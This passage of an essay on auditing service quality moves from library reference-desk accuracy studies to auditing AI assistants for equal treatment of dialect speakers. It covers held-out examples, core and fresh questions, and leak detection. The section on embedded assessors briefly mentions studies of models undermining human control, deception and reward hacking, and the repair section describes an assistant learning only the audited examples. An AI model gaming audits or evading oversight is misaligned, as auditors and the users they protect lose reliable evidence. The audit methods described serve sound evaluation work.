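The department repeated the survey twice more. In 1994 the lowest-scoring system did better than the highest-scoring system had in 1983. Nextgov's *E-learning aimed at librarians* (2002) reports that the course was still in use after 20 years and had become the basis for similar courses across the country.

A library in Columbus, Ohio, was among those that borrowed from Maryland. Information Update's *Style Training* (1995), an article in a university library's newsletter, puts its accuracy at 66 percent before training in 1989, 76 percent in 1991 and 86 percent in 1993. The 1993 survey used 514 questions, which gives a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the training.

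Coaching at work may explain why Maryland succeeded where Hernon and McClure's training failed. Dyson calls it the cornerstone of the programme, and Arthur cites research showing that people often don't carry new skills from a workshop to the job without practice and feedback. Nobody compared the workshop with and without coaching, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. Arthur's library, at Temple University in Philadelphia, tried coaching for a semester. The staff said they liked it, but the library didn't measure accuracy.

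### Nineteen librarians and their scores

At Illinois State, Elzy and colleagues scored each of the 19 librarians separately on about ten questions. The average scores ranged from 7.1 to 13.9 out of 15. A manager who saw these scores would probably want to talk to the lowest-scoring librarian.

Ten questions are far too few to judge a librarian. Scores varied so much from question to question that, even if all 19 librarians had been equally good, their averages would have had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The actual standard deviation was 2.1, so chance could account for nearly two-thirds of the variance (the standard deviation squared) between librarians. Some librarians also had harder questions.

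Elzy and colleagues recommended private talks with low scorers, meetings on each floor about shared problems, and a workshop for the whole library, followed by another test. They had promised staff that the results would not affect annual appraisals. Lancaster, Elzy and Nourie report in Allen's volume that several months later, only six of the 19 librarians had read the comments about themselves, although five had left or were leaving. Only one of the five floors had held its meeting. The researchers heard that each librarian saw no real problem as long as their own performance was satisfactory.

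Childers led a two-day workshop, at which the staff voted on what to improve. Fifteen votes went to knowing the library's resources, seven to giving accurate answers and two to giving complete ones. One librarian with very poor scores set out to improve. The researchers thought the staff had become more aware of the quality of their service, but found it hard to tell whether the service itself was any better.

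They kept their promise about appraisals, although they found it extremely frustrating. They also saw a benefit in having evidence to support moving staff into or out of particular areas. A librarian who had relied on the promise might not have seen much difference between being appraised on that evidence and being moved because of it. Arthur points out that people may be reluctant to practise a new skill in front of a supervisor who also appraises them, which is one reason Maryland and Temple used colleagues as coaches.

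Rettig wanted tests that could trace a failure to the person responsible. He also recognised that a bad policy can make good service impossible, and that the staff are then "every bit as much the victims" as the patrons. Auditors can't distinguish these cases using only a score for each librarian, so they need other evidence to find out why the answers were wrong.

### Looking for causes at Brigham Young

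In addition to asking its 75 hidden questions, Brigham Young University's committee surveyed patrons, the student assistants, their full-time supervisors and the professional librarians. *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service* (Christensen, Benson and colleagues, 1989) combines the results.

The test forms showed where answers went wrong. When students handed patrons a source and explained how to use it, five out of ten patrons got a complete answer, compared with two out of 16 when students gave no explanation. Students referred 11 of the 17 questions they couldn't answer, but Hall reports no appropriate referrals for the 31 questions they answered wrongly or only in part. They seem to have stopped looking as soon as they found something.

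The surveys suggested reasons why students didn't ask for help more often. On a scale from 1 to 5, the professional librarians rated their own availability 4.2, while the students rated it 3.1 and complained that the librarians were always in meetings. Training varied by department, and the library had never decided what share of answers should be correct. The supervisors, who worked most closely with the students, rated the students' overall service 4.2, while the librarians rated it 2.7, which was closer to the test result.

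Christensen and colleagues blamed the decision to take professional librarians off the desks. That goes further than their evidence, because nobody had tested the desks before the change. Professional librarians at Illinois State gave complete and correct answers only 31 percent of the time, though they were asked different questions. The committee also couldn't tell whether referrals were rare because librarians were absent or because students didn't try. Its recommendations made sense either way. It wanted the library to set standards, train everyone the same way, bring the librarians back into the work and keep testing.

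### Correcting a fault instead of a few answers

A library can mistakenly blame its low-scoring staff, and a company can make a similar mistake by correcting only the AI assistant's answers that the auditor complained about. Teaching one librarian how much coal the United States produced in 1868 would improve the next test score but little else. Similarly, a company could add a rule about one pot lid while its assistant kept misreading every question without a verb.

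The auditor can find out which kind of repair the company has made by withholding half of the examples. Suppose an audit finds 60 questions that the assistant repeatedly answers well in standard English and badly in a dialect. The auditor picks 30 at random and sends them to the company. After the repair, the assistant answers 28 of those 30 properly in the dialect but only nine of the 30 withheld questions, which shows that it has learned the examples and the fault remains. Some answers in both halves will improve by luck, so the auditor should compare the halves with each other rather than with the first test.

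The company can identify the accounts that sent the examples by searching its records for their wording, so the auditor should use new accounts for the retest.

Auditors can make a general repair more likely by reporting a pattern, such as "it fails when the question leaves out 'is'", along with the examples. The company can then look for the stage that failed, as Brigham Young did with its surveys. It may be able to tell from its records whether a filter blocked the message, the search tool fetched the wrong page, or the model had the right page and misread it.

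### Core questions and fresh ones

A repeated audit needs a core set of questions that stays the same in every round. If all the questions changed between rounds, an easier set could make the assistant seem to have improved. The audit also needs some questions that nobody has sent to the assistant before.

The core set of questions matters most when the company changes the model. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling primes from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent. The first version of their paper had reported a far larger fall, because every number in the test was prime. Critics showed that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". Repeating the same questions revealed the change in behaviour, but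 interpreting it required different ones.

Core questions also become less useful over time. Each round puts them into the company's records, and the company may train later models on its users' conversations. If someone publishes the questions, the assistant's search tool may find them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this problem by writing new questions to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, although the best models of the time showed little difference.

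An auditor can make the same comparison in every round:

sign of a leak = change in core score − change in fresh score

Suppose the assistant gives usable answers to 85 percent of both sets in January, and by September to 96 percent of the core questions and 87 percent of the fresh ones. The core score has risen by 9 points more than the fresh score, which is too much to put down to chance in a set of 250 questions. The auditor should then rely on the fresh questions and replace the core. A leak is particularly misleading in an audit of equal service, because an assistant that has learned the answers will give them to both groups, and the gap between them on the core questions will shrink.

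This works only if the auditor draws the fresh questions from the same source and by the same rules as the core. Even without signs of a leak, it is sensible to retire a fifth of the core every year and replace it with fresh questions from the last round. The auditor can then publish the retired questions as examples.

### One year's schedule

Suppose a city wants to know whether the assistant on its website serves people who write in African American English as well as it serves those who write in standard English. It plans a round of tests every quarter and another whenever the company changes the model. If the model changes within six weeks of a planned round, the round prompted by the change replaces the planned one. The city's contract requires the company to announce model changes. An outside auditor would have to watch the release notes and the model name on the screen, and might not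 notice an unannounced change until the next quarter.

An ordinary round has 500 matched pairs. The city will investigate if the rate of usable answers is more than 3 points lower for the dialect. If only one answer is usable in 15 percent of pairs, a fair assistant would exceed that threshold by chance in about 4 percent of rounds. Over four rounds, the risk of at least one false alarm could reach 16 percent. The auditor therefore repeats any suspicious result with 500 new questions before accusing anyone. A fair assistant would fail both tests less than once in 500 rounds. An assistant with a real gap of 5 points would fail the first test 88 percent of the time and both tests 77 percent of the time. If a round misses the gap, the next quarter's round could still detect it.

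The dates and results below are invented.

| Date | What happens | Pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | First round, half core and half fresh | 500 | 1.0 |
| 9 March | New model, so another round | 500 | 5.2 |
| 23 March | Confirmation with fresh questions only | 500 | 4.6 |
| 1 April | City notifies the company and sends 30 examples | – | – |
| 8 June | Retest after a repair, fresh questions only | 500 | 4.2 |
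| 30 June | City publishes the results and the company's reply | – | – |
| 20 July | Retest after a second repair, 250 core and 1,250 fresh | 1,500 | 0.8 |
| 14 September | New model, so another round | 500 | 1.4 |

The fresh questions and the examples the company hadn't seen showed that the problem remained, although the company had believed in June that it was solved. The city published on the date it had set in April, which did not depend on the repair working.

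The July retest is three times as large as the others because it has to show that the gap has gone. With 1,500 pairs, the 90 percent range for the gap runs from −0.8 to 2.4 points, within the city's 3-point margin. With 500 pairs, it would have run from −2.0 to 3.6, and the city could not have closed the case. The new model in September then made the July result out of date.

A year of auditing takes 4,000 pairs of messages, or 8,000 in total, plus a few hundred more to find the questions the assistant repeatedly fails. Marking the answers by hand takes about 267 hours. Preparing the questions takes longer, because the city needs 3,250 of them. If two people each spend five minutes on every answer key, that is about 542 hours. Several cities using similar assistants could share much of this work, provided they kept the questions private.

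### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two of the largest AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

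None of these announcements lists equal service as a purpose, so an assistant that misreads a shopper's dialect would fall outside their scope. Anthropic wants assessors to report on the risks of building its models, and OpenAI wants its assessors to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month effort by six people to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

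The arrangements still show what an auditor gains and loses by working inside a company. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. That was an improvement on its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could publish only with approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff (METR, 2026).

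The company also decides how much access to give. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary. An audit of equal service needs much less access. Auditors can publish every question they retire and every answer they get, since none of this is confidential company information.

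### Who could run the audit and make a company act

Harvey and colleagues warn that an audit doesn't by itself lead to consequences for the company, so someone has to plan those consequences. Almost anyone can send the test messages, so possible auditors differ mainly in what they can do about a bad result.

| Who runs it | Independence | Access | Power to get a fault corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
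| The company | None | Complete | Can repair the fault itself |
| Assessors inside the company | Partial | Deep, on the company's terms | Advice, and publicity within limits |
| A regulator | High | Whatever the law allows | Orders and fines, if a law covers the fault |
| A library or city that buys the assistant | Fairly high, though it chose the product | Whatever the contract allows | Can withhold payment or cancel |
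| A consumer organisation | High | The public product | Publicity and advice to buyers |
| Academics | High | The public product | Publicity |

Publishing an audit can get faults corrected. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three companies' programs for identifying gender from photographs. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for this group. This suggests that the three companies repaired their programs because the audit had named them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier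 and the three companies might have tuned their programs to the photographs, which were the same in both audits.

Publicity doesn't always get faults corrected. New York City's chatbot for businesses told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Journalists exposed this in March 2024, but the city kept the chatbot online. Customers of the companies in the face audit could switch to a competitor, while a business owner in New York couldn't switch to another city's chatbot.

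The BBC has tested the accuracy of AI assistants' answers about the news twice, the second time as part of the larger European study of 2025. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent in the BBC's part of the data. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus for equal service only once, so their results can't show whether Amazon has fixed the problem with missing verbs.

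Regulators have the most formal power, but a worse answer about a pot lid may break no law. For a public service, the buyer is probably in the best position to get faults corrected. Maryland's programme began with library administrators who asked for the tests and then sent their staff for training, whereas at Illinois State nobody had to act on the results. A city can write a duty to act into its contract before it signs. The company would have to announce model changes, answer a confirmed finding within 14 days and repair the fault within 60, and the city would hold back a tenth of the fee until a retest on fresh questions showed that the gap had closed. Because the city chose the product and may not want to look foolish, it should hire a university or a consumer organisation to run the tests and give it the right to publish the results without the city's approval.
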